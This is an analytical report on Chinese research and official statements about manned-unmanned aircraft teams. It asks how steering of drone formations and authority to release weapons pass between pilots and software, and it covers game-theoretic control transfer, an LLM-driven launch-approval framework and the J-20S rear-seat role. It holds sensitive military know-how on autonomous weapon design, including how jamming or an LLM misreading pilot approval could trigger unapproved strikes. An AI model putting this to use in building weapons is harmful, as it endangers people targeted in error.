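In *Game-Based Human-Swarm Shared Formation Control Authority Transfer of Manned-Unmanned Aerial Team*, Huo and Duan (2026) of Beihang University propose a method for deciding when control of a formation should pass between a pilot and a swarm of drones. They define five levels of formation autonomy, each a different way for the crewed aircraft and the swarm to cooperate, and use a Stackelberg game to design the transfers of control. They then design control laws for the different levels, which turn the chosen strategy into the swarm's movement.

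These five levels describe how a formation works and are separate from the five levels of drone ability that Zhang Pu and Chai borrowed from self-driving cars. A highly capable drone could still fly at a low level of formation autonomy because the pilot wanted to position it manually.

*CoNav-UAV* (2026), a study of drone navigation, describes a Stackelberg game as one in which a leader commits to an action, anticipating the follower's best response, and the follower sees the action and makes that response. In the navigation game, the leader assigns a target, the follower chooses its movements over the next several steps, and the leader can then choose again. In this report's terms, the leader has task authority and the follower steers.

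The leader in such a game doesn't have to be a person or the senior member of the team. *Leader–Follower Formation Reconfiguration Control for Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Multiplayer Stackelberg–Nash Game* (2025), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, applies a game of this kind to fixed-wing drones changing formation. In Huo and Duan's setting, a pilot could move first by choosing a level, and the swarm could respond with a formation. Or software could set the level, and the pilot could respond by steering or turning to other work.

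Huo and Duan use the Stackelberg model to find a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium in some games but not all, because a Stackelberg leader may benefit from sticking to a choice that it would want to change once the follower had responded.

### An illustration with two levels and two workloads

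The following example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than Huo and Duan's model. Software first chooses whether the pilot steers the formation or the drones steer themselves. The pilot sees this choice and then either pays attention to the formation or works on something else.

The software scores formations out of 10 and tries to maximize that score. The pilot also values a good formation but subtracts points for the effort it takes. Steering takes off 2 points if the pilot is calm and 8 if the pilot is busy. Watching the drones steer takes off half as many.

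| Who has control | What the pilot does | Formation score | Pilot's payoff when calm | Pilot's payoff when busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Steers | 9 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| Pilot | Works on something else | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Drones | Watches them | 8 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Drones | Works on something else | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A calm pilot who has control will steer, because steering is worth 7 to the pilot and not steering is worth 2. The formation will then score 9. If the drones have control, the calm pilot will watch them and the formation will score only 8, so the software leaves control with the pilot.

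A busy pilot who has control will neglect the formation, because other work is worth 2 to the pilot and steering is worth only 1, and the score will drop to 2. If the drones have control, the pilot will still turn to other work, but the score will be 6, so the software gives control to the drones. If the software had assumed that the pilot would keep steering, it would have given the pilot control based on a predicted score of 9, and the actual score would have been 2.

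In both cases, neither side could do better by changing its choice alone, so the Stackelberg solution is also a Nash equilibrium.

In this example, the drones take control when the effort of steering rises above 7. If a pilot's effort hovered around 7, control would pass back and forth every few seconds, and the pilot could lose track of whether the drones were steering. Designers can prevent this by using two thresholds, for example by giving the drones control when the effort rises above 7.5 and returning it to the pilot only when the effort falls below 5.

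### What changing a formation involves

Huo and Duan report in their abstract that, in simulation, their method achieved the best changes of formation over time and reduced the pilot's control workload. "Best" depends on what the designers chose to measure. The lower workload is encouraging, but the benefit in a cockpit would also depend on how well the system judged the pilot's state and whether the pilot trusted the drones enough to stop watching them.

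An earlier simulation shows roughly how long a formation change can take. *Formation transformation strategy for manned/unmanned aerial vehicle formation based on human-machine cooperation* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2020) simulates a crewed aircraft flying at 8,000 meters and Mach 0.8, with drones that could fly between Mach 0.7 and 0.9. At that height, the drones' top speed is about 31 meters per second faster than the crewed aircraft's speed, so a drone 3 kilometers behind would need more than a minute and a half to draw level. The drones could turn by no more than 0.063 radians per second, so a right-angle turn would take about 25 seconds.

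A pilot could easily go from calm to busy in that time, so control might have to shift while several drones were crossing one another's paths. The pilot or software taking over would need information on where each drone was and where it was going. It may be safer to let the drones finish a maneuver before the pilot takes back control, unless the pilot has spotted a danger that the software missed.

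### Intervening in a drone's decisions

Huo and Duan's method passes control of the formation in both directions between pilot and drones. Chen and colleagues, at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, instead let the drone make decisions by default and the crewed leader intervene. They designed three intervention strategies for different levels of decision. In their simulations, the drone adapted to changes around it, and the limited interventions reduced the leader's workload while keeping decisions effective and feasible.

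Chen and colleagues model the drone's decisions with fuzzy cognitive maps, which are networks of factors such as threat and fuel. Each link in the network has a number for how strongly one factor raises or lowers another. They combine two extended versions of the technique so that the drone can interact with other systems and change its decisions as the situation develops.

A small map with invented numbers shows how an intervention might work. The drone rates the threat at 0.8, its fuel at 0.5 and its confidence in the target at 0.9. Threat pushes it toward retreat with a strength of 0.9, and fuel pushes it away from retreat with a strength of 0.4. Confidence pushes it toward attack with a strength of 0.8, and threat pushes it away from attack with a strength of 0.6. The totals are:

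- retreat: 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.52
- attack: 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24

The drone therefore selects retreat. The crew could override this result by ordering it to stay. Alternatively, if they know that the supposed missile launcher is a decoy, they could lower the threat value to 0.2. Retreat then falls to −0.02 and attack rises to 0.60.

The crew has only corrected a fact, but the correction has changed the drone's preferred action to an attack. Unless the drone has to request permission to fire, the correction leads to a strike that the crew never explicitly approved. A designer who wants the crew to keep release authority therefore can't rely on the crew's ability to intervene, and needs a separate approval step before the drone can fire.

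Zhong, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive cooperative decision-making of manned-unmanned aerial vehicle combat system*, also use a form of fuzzy cognitive map, for interactive decisions between crewed and unmanned aircraft. A decision can be interactive without shifting authority, which moves only if one side gains a power to decide that it didn't have before. For example, a drone could propose a route, the pilot could rule out one valley, and the drone could return with another plan, all while the pilot kept the final say.

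Hao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered UAV–MAV Teaming in Adversarial Scenarios*, try to reduce the need for such exchanges. They use predictions of intention to give the team "tacit understanding", the ability to work together without discussing every detail. If the drone can tell that the pilot is about to turn toward a bomber, it can move into a supporting position without an order. But Che and colleagues list imperfect inference of intent among the problems that hold back a cockpit assistant for airline pilots. A drone that misreads a turn may do little harm, but it should not treat a prediction that the pilot wants to shoot as permission to fire.

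There seems to be little research on drones that maneuver under limited human supervision. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) write in *Research on MAV-UAV cooperative air combat maneuver decision* that such studies are rare, and that work on drones in air combat mainly considers fully autonomous maneuvering. Even the studies that include limited supervision are about where the drone should fly.

### Adjustable autonomy in a mixed team

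A larger team raises the question of who may hand authority to whom. *Design method of organizational structure for MAVs and UAVs heterogeneous team*, which Chen Jun of the 2015 intervention study wrote with Qiu, Rong and Gao in 2018, distinguishes three kinds of relationship between team members: cooperation, supervisory control and decision-making authorization.

Several aircraft could share these roles. A J-20S could supervise a drone's flight while an airborne command post authorized the drone's decisions, and the drone could cooperate with a second drone supervised by another fighter. If the J-20S then handed the first drone to that fighter, only the supervisory relationship would have to change.

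Chen and his coauthors also account for how much decision-making information a member can process and how long decisions take. Both limits matter when six drones send requests to one crew at once. Adjustable autonomy gives the structure some flexibility to handle such peaks. The researchers report that their method still worked in simulations of different battlefields and interventions.

Here, the autonomy of team members within a network of relationships can change, which is broader than the control of a formation that Huo and Duan discuss. "Decision-making authorization" could include permission to fire, but it could equally mean permission to choose a route or reassign a task.

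### Formation control is not permission to fire

When Huo and Duan's swarm takes control of the formation, it gains authority to steer but not to release weapons, because a drone can choose its own place in a formation and still need a person to approve every shot. Zhang and colleagues' survey likewise treats formation control and command decision-making as separate key technologies. Conversely, a pilot could steer a drone by hand while its software fired at incoming missiles under a preset rule.

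Control of the formation and approval to attack can affect each other if the crew has given broad approval. Suppose the crew has approved attacks on any radar of a certain type inside a marked area. While the pilot steers the formation, the bomb-carrying drone stays outside that area. The pilot then gets busy, and the swarm takes over the formation. The software moves the bomb-carrying drone two kilometers forward to fill a gap left by a damaged drone. It is now inside the area, where it detects a radar of the approved type and attacks.

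The crew's approval covered the attack and nobody transferred release authority, but the transfer of steering determined whether the approval took effect. Designers could prevent this by keeping armed drones out of approved attack areas until a person agrees to let them enter, or by suspending broad approvals whenever control of the formation changes.

### Could release authority move automatically?

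None of these studies clearly shows release authority passing automatically from a person to a drone. The closest example is the 2008 simulation from Northwestern Polytechnical University, in which each operator supervised three combat drones. Its engineers gave every task one of four levels of authorization. At the manual level the operator plans and carries out the task, and at the autonomous level the drone does both. The two levels in between, permission and veto, match the approval and the timed veto on the ten-level automation scale.

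Operators set these levels before the mission, and the levels could change with the situation. The engineers thought the veto was well suited to work between people and drones but risky, so they wanted rules specifying which tasks could use it. Weapon authorization, for example, should be manual and only rarely use the veto, they said.

In the simulated mission, drones carrying two guided missiles each joined crewed aircraft in attacking air defenses on an island. The drones handled their own flight and communications. Drones and operators shared the work of finding and identifying targets, while the commander and operator authorized weapons use under the rules of engagement. If instructions conflicted, the design put a person's direct command in an emergency first. It ranked the control station's plans above the drone's own because the station had information from more sources.

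When the link failed, however, the authorization level of some tasks rose automatically, and the drone assessed the situation, planned and acted alone. The engineers didn't say whether weapon authorization was one of those tasks. If it was, jamming alone could have shifted the authority to release weapons from the operator to the drone. Their general rule on weapons suggests that they didn't intend this, but the rule left room for a veto, which an operator can't send when the link is down.

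A game like the one above could also move release authority, with troubling results. Say that a correct shot by the drone is worth 6 points, a request that a busy pilot leaves unanswered is worth 2, and a strike on the wrong target costs 100. If the drone is wrong with probability *q*, letting it decide is worth

6(1 − *q*) − 100*q*.

This is better than 2 only if *q* is below 4/106, or about 3.8 percent. With a penalty of 1,000 points, *q* would have to be below about 0.4 percent. The designers would have to choose the penalty themselves and estimate *q* for conditions that the drone may never have met, including an enemy's attempts to deceive it.

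Workload is also a poor trigger for transferring weapon release authority. The pilot is likely to be busiest when several drones reach their targets together, so the system would hand over that authority when the most weapons were about to be used. The same timing helps with steering, because it frees the pilot to look at the targets. Designers can keep that benefit by using the game to shift control of the formation but not of weapon release.

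## Simulated air combat in which the drone asks permission to fire

Shi and colleagues, from Beihang University and the company that builds the J-20, simulated a team in which software flies the drones and a pilot approves every shot. Their 2024 framework uses a large language model to turn the pilot's plain-language instructions into tasks for the drones. They designed it for a pilot who flies the fighter and commands the drones alone, because carrying drone operators would make the fighter heavier and less agile.

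Shi and colleagues make approval to fire a separate step in the drone's program, so we can see exactly where the drone stops and what makes it continue. Many other Chinese engineering papers treat approval as part of "attack".

They write that having the drone wait for authorization at moments such as weapon release reduces conflicts between its autonomy and existing ethical, moral and legal frameworks, but they don't cite a particular law. They also write that a fully autonomous combat companion is the ultimate goal of countries around the world, but that technology, safety and ethics make it hard to achieve in the near term. They may therefore see the approval step as something designers could drop later. Requiring approval is stricter than China's position at the United Nations, under which people must be able to suspend a weapon but needn't approve each shot.

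### From a sentence to a missile

Before takeoff, each drone receives a library of policies, which are short programs for tasks such as flying in formation, searching for targets or launching a missile. The air combat library has eight policies. The language model picks a policy and tracks its progress, but it doesn't steer the aircraft or invent tactics.

An order for drone 1 to launch a missile at target 1, for example, reaches the drone over the data link as plain text. Shi and colleagues typed their orders, so a pilot who wanted to speak them would also need speech recognition. The drone's software inserts the text into a fixed question about whether this aircraft has to carry out the order, and instructs the model to return only 1 for yes or 0 for no. If the model returns 1, the software sends a second question that lists the stored policies and asks which one fits best. The model returns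 the number of the missile-launch policy, and the drone starts that policy.

| Step | What the drone does | What ends the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns toward the target | Its heading is within 10 degrees of the target's direction |
| 2 | Switches on its radar and locks on | It has information about the target |
| 3 | Requests launch authorization | The pilot grants it |
| 4 | Launches a missile | The missile has left the aircraft |

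Three layers of control software fly the drone. The top layer chooses a tactical action, such as turning toward an enemy aircraft. The middle layer converts that action into a maneuver with a desired speed and turn, and the bottom layer moves the control surfaces and the throttle.

The drone reports back when any of nine events occurs, including a new target, an equipment fault, a missile warning or the end of a task. The pilot sees these reports as changes in icons, text and color. Most need no answer, but a weapon launch or a low-altitude dive requires one because Shi and colleagues class both as high-risk.

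Step 3 ends only when the pilot approves the request. This requirement corresponds to level 5 on the ten-level automation scale. If the pilot is busy or misses the request, the drone holds its fire. The policy has no time limit and no separate branch for a refusal, although the pilot could presumably send the drone elsewhere with a new order.

The language model also helps decide when a step is over, which could weaken the approval step. For example, when a drone has to climb to 8,000 meters, the software gives the model the drone's current altitude of 5,000 meters, specifies that the error must fall below 100 meters, and prompts it to decide whether the climb should end. Ordinary code could make this comparison instantly and reliably. The general procedure implies that the model handles step 3, the approval step, in the same way. If so, it also judges whether the pilot has granted permission,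 and answering "1" by mistake would release a missile.

Moscioni lists hallucinations, meaning false outputs that look plausible, among the limits of AI wingmen. Shi and colleagues do not describe an independent weapon lock that would catch one. Designers could add a cockpit switch that sends a code directly to the missile launcher, bypassing the language model.

### A search order can lead to a request to fire

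Each policy can have a default successor, which the drone starts if the pilot has given it nothing else to do. The default sequence is to search, launch a missile, guide it, and search again.

A pilot might therefore tell a drone only to search to the north. When the drone found an aircraft, it would turn toward it, lock on and request permission to fire, although nobody had ordered an attack. The pilot would still decide whether to fire, but the drone would have proposed the target. This is in some tension with another part of the design, in which Shi and colleagues let only the pilot allocate targets because the drones can't analyze a mission's requirements by themselves.

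The drone follows two policies without being ordered to. If it detects an incoming missile, it turns away and flies straight at full speed until the warning ends. If it comes within 1,000 meters of a friendly aircraft, it also turns away. It then resumes its earlier task without consulting the pilot. Automating these moves is sensible, but the pilot could approve an earlier request to fire while the drone is evading a missile, and the design has no rule on whether that approval would still count once the drone resumes its task.

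If the aircraft guiding a missile in flight can no longer do so, another aircraft in the team takes over automatically. The pilot has to give authorization before a drone fires a missile, but does not have to authorize this transfer.

### One engagement, with the clock stopped

Shi and colleagues tested the framework in beyond-visual-range combat, in which aircraft find each other by radar and fire long-range missiles. The red side, with one crewed aircraft and two drones, had to intercept the blue side's two crewed fighters and shoot down or drive off both without losing its own crewed aircraft.

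All five aircraft used an open-source flight model of the American F-16, with these differences:

| Characteristic | Crewed aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | No special limit | Mach 0.85, without afterburner |
| Radar range against a one-square-meter target | 120 km | 96 km (100 km in the paper's summary of the setup) |
| Radar cross-section | 1 square meter | 0.01 square meters from the front, 1 from other directions |
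| Missiles | 8 | 4 |

Because the drones had a low frontal radar cross-section, a blue fighter could detect one flying straight at it from only about 38 kilometers under the paper's radar formula, while the drone could detect the fighter from 96. A drone that turned away from a missile would lose much of this protection, because its side and rear were as visible to radar as a crewed fighter.

The two sides started about 150 kilometers apart at an altitude of 8 kilometers. The operator sent the drones to search 20 degrees to the left and right of the crewed aircraft, which flew between them with its radar on. Red's crewed aircraft found both Blue fighters. Blue detected the crewed aircraft but neither drone.

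The operator then ordered each drone to attack one fighter. The crewed aircraft fired a missile at each fighter from about 85 kilometers away. The drones requested permission to fire, received it and fired too. The crewed aircraft dived to about 5,000 meters to guide its missiles, and at about 60 kilometers it handed their guidance to the drones and turned away. Missiles hit both blue fighters, and the drones climbed back to 8,000 meters to look for more targets.

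The run shows that the parts of the framework can work together. Shi and colleagues also write that the framework reduces the pilot's burden, but they report only this one engagement, with no workload scores and no comparison with another way of controlling drones.

They also paused the simulation whenever the operator entered a command and ignored the time the language model took to respond. As the distance between the two sides fell from 85 to 60 kilometers, the operator fired two missiles, approved two drone launches, ordered a dive, turned the aircraft around and told each drone to take over a missile. If both sides were flying at between Mach 0.85 and Mach 1.2, they would have closed those 25 kilometers in about 35 to 50 seconds. Without the pauses, a pilot would have had to make one of these eight inputs every four to six seconds while also flying and watching for missiles. Saying a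 sentence that tells a drone to take over a missile takes most of that time. The model must also answer at least two questions before the drone acts on each order.

Shi and colleagues used Spark 3.5 Max, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, through an online connection. Their design, however, puts the model on the drone, where its speed would depend on the computer the aircraft could carry.

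This was also an easy test of the model's understanding of language. The framework is supposed to handle free phrasing, but the orders followed a template that named the drone, the target and the policy. A harder test would include an order like "stay on the left one, but don't do anything yet". The matching question has no "none of these" option, so the model has to pick a policy even when nothing in the library fits. The approval step would catch a mistaken choice to launch a missile, but not a mistaken choice to disengage, which could leave the crewed aircraft without support.

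### A perfect data link and perfect identification

The simulated data link had no delay, no lost messages and unlimited capacity as long as the aircraft were within 200 kilometers of each other, so every request and answer got through. The test therefore can't show whether a team that depends on approval can still fight when an enemy jams the link. The risk of jamming is the main Chinese argument for letting drones fire without approval.

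As written, the launch policy would keep a drone that has lost contact waiting at step 3 for permission to fire. The rule is clear and cautious, but it could endanger the drone. If the drone kept flying toward a blue fighter from 85 kilometers away, the fighter's radar could detect it after roughly 75 to 90 seconds, and the fighter could then shoot at it while it was still waiting.

A designer might let the drone fire without permission after, say, 30 seconds without contact. The drone would then wait if the pilot hesitated but attack if jamming cut the pilot off, so an enemy could provoke an unapproved shot just by jamming the link. A simulation could compare losses and mistaken shots under this rule with those under rules that keep the drone waiting or send it home. It would have to include link failures, because the three rules produce the same result when the link never fails.

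The test also left out the risk of breaking radio silence, because the crewed aircraft had its radar on from the start and using the radio added little to the risk it already faced.

The simulated radar also made the decision to fire easy. When it detected an aircraft, it reported the aircraft's type and whether it was friend or foe. The only errors Shi and colleagues describe were small ones in direction and distance. The scenario had no airliners or decoys. The test showed that the drone could receive approval, but the pilot had no reason to refuse either request, so it did not show whether a person could recognize when to refuse.

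### Software that advises a pilot and software that fights one

China Electronics Technology Group's 28th Research Institute presented another approach, an "intelligent air-combat staff officer", at the Zhuhai airshow in September 2021. *R2-D2机器人成为现实* (Xu, 2021) compares it to the robot that helps pilots in *Star Wars*. The institute built the software for a formation's lead pilot, who has to judge the situation, command the other aircraft and fly, all within a very short time. It suggests a strategy almost at once.

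In this mode, the pilot can take the advice or ignore it. Xu, a reporter, tried the system in a simulated fighter at a trade show and easily destroyed a virtual enemy. The victory is weak evidence about real combat, but it suggests how heavily a person might rely on such advice, since someone without a fighter pilot's training can hardly judge whether a suggested shot is a good one.

In a second mode, the software controls a formation of simulated fighters against a person in a replica cockpit. It assesses threats, predicts what the opponent wants to do and maneuvers, reportedly much faster than a pilot. Li Qingwei, deputy director of the laboratory behind it, also described software that learns from pilots' experience and real exercise data. Xu mentions no one who approves the software's attacks in this second mode, whereas a person makes the final choice in the first.

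Engineers at the Chengdu institute that designed the J-20 had already considered moving this kind of software from training into combat. *Intelligent virtual training partner in embedded training system of fighter* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2019) proposed an AI training partner that would improve by practising against pilots and copies of itself. Once it matched or surpassed people in tactics, designers could use it in unmanned combat aircraft.

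Software used as a sparring partner can fire virtual missiles at any time without permission. If designers put it in an armed drone and want a person to approve each shot, they have to add that step and probably retrain the software, because tactics that work with instant launches may fail when approval takes ten seconds.

### Drones that draw fire

In a better-known Chinese simulation, a J-20 with two or three drones beat an American F-22 in 95 percent of simulated fights, according to the EurAsian Times article *China’s J-20 ‘Defeats’ U.S. F-22 Raptor In Simulated Fight Between Stealth Fighters*. The team, led by a researcher named Zhang, had deliberately given the Chinese aircraft weaker radar and stealth than the F-22.

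But 19FortyFive points out that the F-22 had no drones of its own. Its opponent's drones scouted ahead and shared targeting data, and some exposed themselves to draw the F-22's missiles. An F-22 with wingmen might have done much better, so the 95 percent figure measures the value of drones when the enemy has none.

Sending a drone to draw fire uses task authority, since someone decides to risk the aircraft but nobody releases a weapon. A decoy can be useful without permission to shoot, so if jamming cut it off, it could keep distracting the enemy without the danger of an unapproved shot. The win rate doesn't separate what the decoys contributed from what the attacking drones did. Finding out how much the missiles added would require a run with unarmed drones.

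### Rules that a person can check

The 2026 air-combat paper from the Air Force Engineering University and its partners, listed in English under Chen and colleagues, proposes a more general architecture for how a team makes decisions. (This is a different group from the Chen team that studied limited intervention in 2015.) The architecture has one layer for setting out what each kind of air combat requires, a second for developing the decision-making technology, and a third for testing it in simulation. The researchers discuss how to build five key parts of the architecture, and they demonstrate these parts in "micro-tasks", small pieces of a larger mission.

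In an architecture like this, a rule on weapon release belongs in the first layer, because adding it at the simulation stage would mean redesigning what came before. Micro-tasks help find faults in one part of a system, but they can't show what happens when a pilot has to handle several parts at once.

Chen and colleagues cite a strategy for crewed-unmanned teams that several of the same researchers published in 2026, *Fully Interpretable SECA Rule-Driven Manned-Unmanned Teaming Confrontation Strategy*, by Ding, Ru, Lü and Mo. SECA stands for State-Event-Condition-Action. A rule of this kind specifies what an aircraft should do if a certain event occurs while it is in a certain state, provided that some condition holds. For a drone's missile launch, a rule might read:

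- State: approaching an assigned target
- Event: the target comes within missile range
- Condition: the radar has locked on and the pilot has approved this target
- Action: launch one missile

This example is not from the paper, but it shows the appeal of the approach. An inspector could list every rule that ends in a launch and check that each requires approval. That is much harder with a neural network trained by trial and error. Lü and Ding also study such networks in *The autonomous decision-making method for beyond visual range air combat*, a paper by Lv, Wang and colleagues. Ding and his coauthors call their strategy a "deep human-machine collaboration framework", a term that could describe a system in which the pilot approves each shot or one in which the pilot only assigns tasks.

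A separate study by Wang et al. reports results for SECA rules in autonomous aircraft. It divides an engagement into four phases and uses 25 rules. In eight scenarios against two other rule-based opponents, the system won more than 60 percent of its fights from every direction of attack. It did the same in two-against-two and three-against-three fights. Under severe electronic interference, its win rate was about 60 percent.

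The rule-based drones in that last result didn't have to ask permission before firing, so their success under jamming may not carry over to drones that do. If the launch rule required a pilot's approval, jamming could block the reply and the win rate might fall sharply. Running the same scenarios with and without the approval rule would measure how much military advantage a team loses by keeping a person in the decision.

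A readable rule can require that the pilot has approved the target, but it can't ensure that the pilot looked at the target properly.

### Approval by habit

A pilot who approves a shot without judging it adds a delay but no protection. Suppose 2 percent of a drone's requests are for the wrong target. If the pilot catches half of these, 1 percent of the requests lead to a wrong shot. If the pilot approves everything, the figure is 2 percent, the same as if the drone had fired without asking.

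Good software can encourage this habit. At the same error rate, a run of 50 requests has about a 36 percent chance of being entirely correct. In that case, a pilot who checks each one carefully finds no errors and learns to see checking as a waste of time. The next request may arrive when the pilot is as busy as the Beihang operator, who made eight inputs in half a minute. Approving it takes one word, while questioning it means looking at the sensor data, perhaps sending the drone closer, and accepting that the enemy may fire first.

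Refusing is even harder because the drone has already turned toward the target and locked on when it asks, so the pilot would have to interrupt an attack in progress. If the drone reached that point through its default successor, the pilot may be seeing the target for the first time.

Better explanations might help. *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle collaborative interpretable method for intelligent air combat* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies the key decision points in a flight and calculates how much each piece of information contributed to the software's choice. For example, a display could then show the pilot that the drone identified an aircraft as a bomber mainly from its speed, which an airliner might share. This would be valuable in training and in reviews after a mission, but a pilot with five seconds to answer may read only the recommendation.

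None of the simulated battles above measured how often pilots would approve a wrong target. The Beihang operator handled two correct requests with the clock stopped, and the SECA aircraft had no pilot. In a scenario where every contact is hostile, approving everything is the fastest way to win, so a careless pilot would score better on win rate than a careful one.

Chinese researchers have run tests with people, but Litan, Zhang Xinyue, Che and their colleagues report results on flexible authorization, display controls and shared steering, not on whether people approve wrong targets. A faster interface, such as touch or voice control, could make habitual approval more likely because it shortens the time needed to approve a target but not the time needed to examine it.

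A suitable experiment could use a simulator instead of real drones. Trained pilots would fly it at full speed while software sent them dozens of requests to fire, a few of them at an airliner, a decoy or a friendly aircraft. Researchers would count how many of these wrong requests the pilots refused, then repeat the test with more drones, a slower link and an opponent that shot back. They would also need to count the correct requests that pilots refused or answered too late, because pilots could avoid every wrong target by refusing all requests.

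The US Navy has facilities that could host such an experiment. NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics* describes F-35 pilots working with simulated drones at a center in Maryland that trains hundreds of pilots a year. China's sparring software and replica cockpits could also be used for it if the researchers gave the pilots some requests to fire that they ought to refuse.

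## What Chinese sources say the J-20S rear-seat operator decides

In the Beihang simulation, one pilot flew the fighter, commanded two drones and answered their requests to fire. The J-20S has a second crew member who could take over all the drone work. Chinese officials and commentators have discussed this role publicly since 2021. By November 2026 they had listed many duties, including assigning targets, but had not said whether the rear-seat operator gives a drone permission to fire.

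### Public statements from 2021 to 2026

In January 2021, AVIC, whose Chengdu subsidiary builds the J-20, released a video with an unexplained computer-generated picture of four two-seat J-20s. Zhao (2021), in *AVIC building twin-seat version of top fighter jet*, asked two specialists about the extra seat. Fu Qianshao, who had served in the PLA Air Force for decades, expected its occupant to run electronic warfare equipment or coordinate strikes by the fighter and attack drones. Wang Yanan, editor-in-chief of the magazine Aerospace Knowledge, said a J-20 working with a drone swarm would need one crew member just to control the drones.

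That September, reporters at the Zhuhai airshow asked the J-20's chief designer, Yang Wei, about a two-seat version. According to Xinmin Weekly, a Shanghai magazine, he jokingly asked whether such an aircraft existed, then said that if it did, it would certainly not be a trainer and its purpose would be 装备提升, roughly "improving the equipment". Chen's *Video Of Mysterious Chinese Twin-seat Stealth Fighter Emerges* gives the purpose as increasing combat effectiveness. Neither version mentions drones, although Chen adds that drawings at the show presented the two-seater as a "mother ship" for them.

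A prototype was taxiing by October 2021 and flew the next month, according to The Aviationist's *China Officially Unveils The J-20S, The World’s First Two-Seat Stealth Fighter* (2024). Xinmin Weekly then tried to explain Yang's hint, arguing that a second seat for bombing alone would be extravagant because China already had the J-16 for heavy bombing and a J-20 carrying bombs under its wings would lose much of its stealth. The magazine described a rear-seat operator who would work the radar and weapons and also control drones, but it took part of this description from the American website The War Zone. Chinese and foreign accounts of the J-20S may therefore agree because one is repeating the other.

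On October 12, 2022, a program on the state broadcaster CCTV showed an animated two-seat J-20 commanding several stealth drones that resembled the GJ-11, according to Chan's *Drones to become ‘loyal wingmen’ for China’s advanced J-20 stealth fighter jets*. The program said the second seat was for a "weapons officer".

AVIC confirmed the J-20S at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024, where it displayed a half-size model. Its spokesman, Wu Jiwei, listed tactical command and control among the fighter's abilities and said it could team with unmanned aircraft in air combat. Kadidal points out in *Two-seat J-20 emerges as potential combat C2 aircraft* that China usually reserves the letter "S" for trainers. AVIC, however, presented the J-20S as a combat fighter, in line with Yang's hint.

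The J-20S itself first appeared in public at the Beijing parade on September 3, 2025. CCTV later broadcast two longer explanations of its role. The first, from a military program, appeared online in March 2026 as 央视新闻's *全球唯一双座隐身战机!歼-20S跨界作战有多震撼* (2026). The second was a report on the whole J-20 family on November 1, 2026.

### The front seat and the rear seat

The November report describes the crew's division of work in the most detail. According to a Chinese summary, 北青网's *双座隐身战机歼-20S有多强 拓展未来空战模式* (2026), the front-seat pilot concentrates on air combat and tactical flying. The rear-seat operator commands the unmanned formation, manages the overall battle picture, handles "intelligent coordination" and plans missions against land and sea targets.

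The commentator Wang Mingliang gives more detail in a Japanese version of the same report, 人民網日本語版's *新世代ステルス戦闘機「殲20」「殲20A」「殲20S」の違いは何か* (2026). He says the rear-seat operator runs the fighter's own sensors and communications, and also gives other aircraft information, indicates targets to them, assigns their combat tasks, and coordinates and controls the whole operation.

This means the rear-seat operator can assign tasks to the drones, if "other aircraft" includes them. If one drone in the radar strike broke down, the operator would decide whether the other took over its job. It is less clear whether the operator chooses targets. The Japanese text describes the operator as "indicating" targets, which could mean passing on a position and leaving the rest to the receiving aircraft. In Li's English account for Global Times, the operator helps "assign targets", which comes closer to choosing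 what each aircraft attacks. Neither account covers weapon release or abort.

The versions also differ about who commands. The Japanese text calls the rear-seat operator a kind of commander of the air combat system. 北青网 gives that title to the aircraft, and Li calls the operator a "mission coordinator". All three articles retell one CCTV broadcast, so these differences probably come from editing and translation. None of the titles is strong evidence of who has authority.

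It is unclear who fires the fighter's own missiles. If the front-seat pilot is responsible for defeating the enemy in air combat, the pilot presumably launches them. But CCTV's 2022 program put a weapons officer in the rear seat, and Song Zhongping, a retired PLA officer, told China Daily that two-seat fighters normally have a weapons operator there. The pilot might fire at aircraft while the operator attacks ships and ground sites. That would fit the rear-seat operator's role in planning surface strikes, but no Chinese account explicitly describes this division.

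The arrangement matters most when a drone guides the fighter's missile. The rear-seat operator would watch the drone's track of the target, while the pilot in front might control the missile launch. If the operator noticed that the drone had confused two aircraft, he or she would have to warn the pilot before launch.

### Attack orders and coordination

The public statements fall along a range from general remarks about command to specific remarks about strikes.

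| Date and speaker | Role described | Do drones attack? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021, Fu Qianshao | The rear seat coordinates strikes by the fighter and attack drones | Yes |
| September 2021, Yang Wei | The two-seater is not a trainer | Not mentioned |
| October 2022, CCTV | A two-seat J-20 commands several stealth attack drones | Implied by the type of drone |
| November 2024, Wu Jiwei of AVIC | The fighter commands and teams up with drones in air combat | Not specified |
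| November 2024, Song Zhongping | The fighter guides drones to carry out strikes | Yes |
| November 2024, Zhang Xuefeng | The second pilot commands wingmen, some of which launch weapons | Yes |
| March 2026, Wei Dongxu | The fighter guides stealth fighters and attack drones in joint strikes at sea | Yes |
| March 2026, Wang Mingzhi | The fighter makes command decisions, allocates tasks and performs "cooperative engagement control" | Possibly |
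| November 2026, Wang Mingliang | The rear seat indicates targets and assigns combat tasks | Possibly, as one of the tasks |

Even the statements about strikes don't describe an order to fire. Song and Wei both use the word "guide", which could mean sending a drone a target's position, leading it to the area or approving its attack. A ground controller, for example, can guide a fighter toward an intruder without permitting the pilot to shoot.

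Wang Mingzhi's phrase, 协同交战控制, may come closest to release authority. The US Navy uses a similar term, "cooperative engagement capability", for a network that lets one ship fire at a target another ship's radar is tracking. Controlling such an engagement could include choosing who shoots and when. But Wang Mingzhi doesn't define the phrase, and he applies it to the J-20S as a whole, so the phrase doesn't show which crew member is responsible.

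Zhang Xuefeng, a military expert quoted in Global Times' *China debuts scale model of J-20S* (2024), distinguishes wingmen that act as outside sensors from wingmen that launch weapons. He told the newspaper's Chinese edition that the J-20S is like a number 10 in football, the playmaker who can score but also sets up goals for others. The drones would be the teammates who score. Taken literally, the comparison leaves the decision to fire to the drone, since a playmaker doesn't decide whether the striker shoots. Zhang was probably describing teamwork, not who authorizes firing, but his comparison fits a drone that fires on its own at least as well as one that waits for permission.

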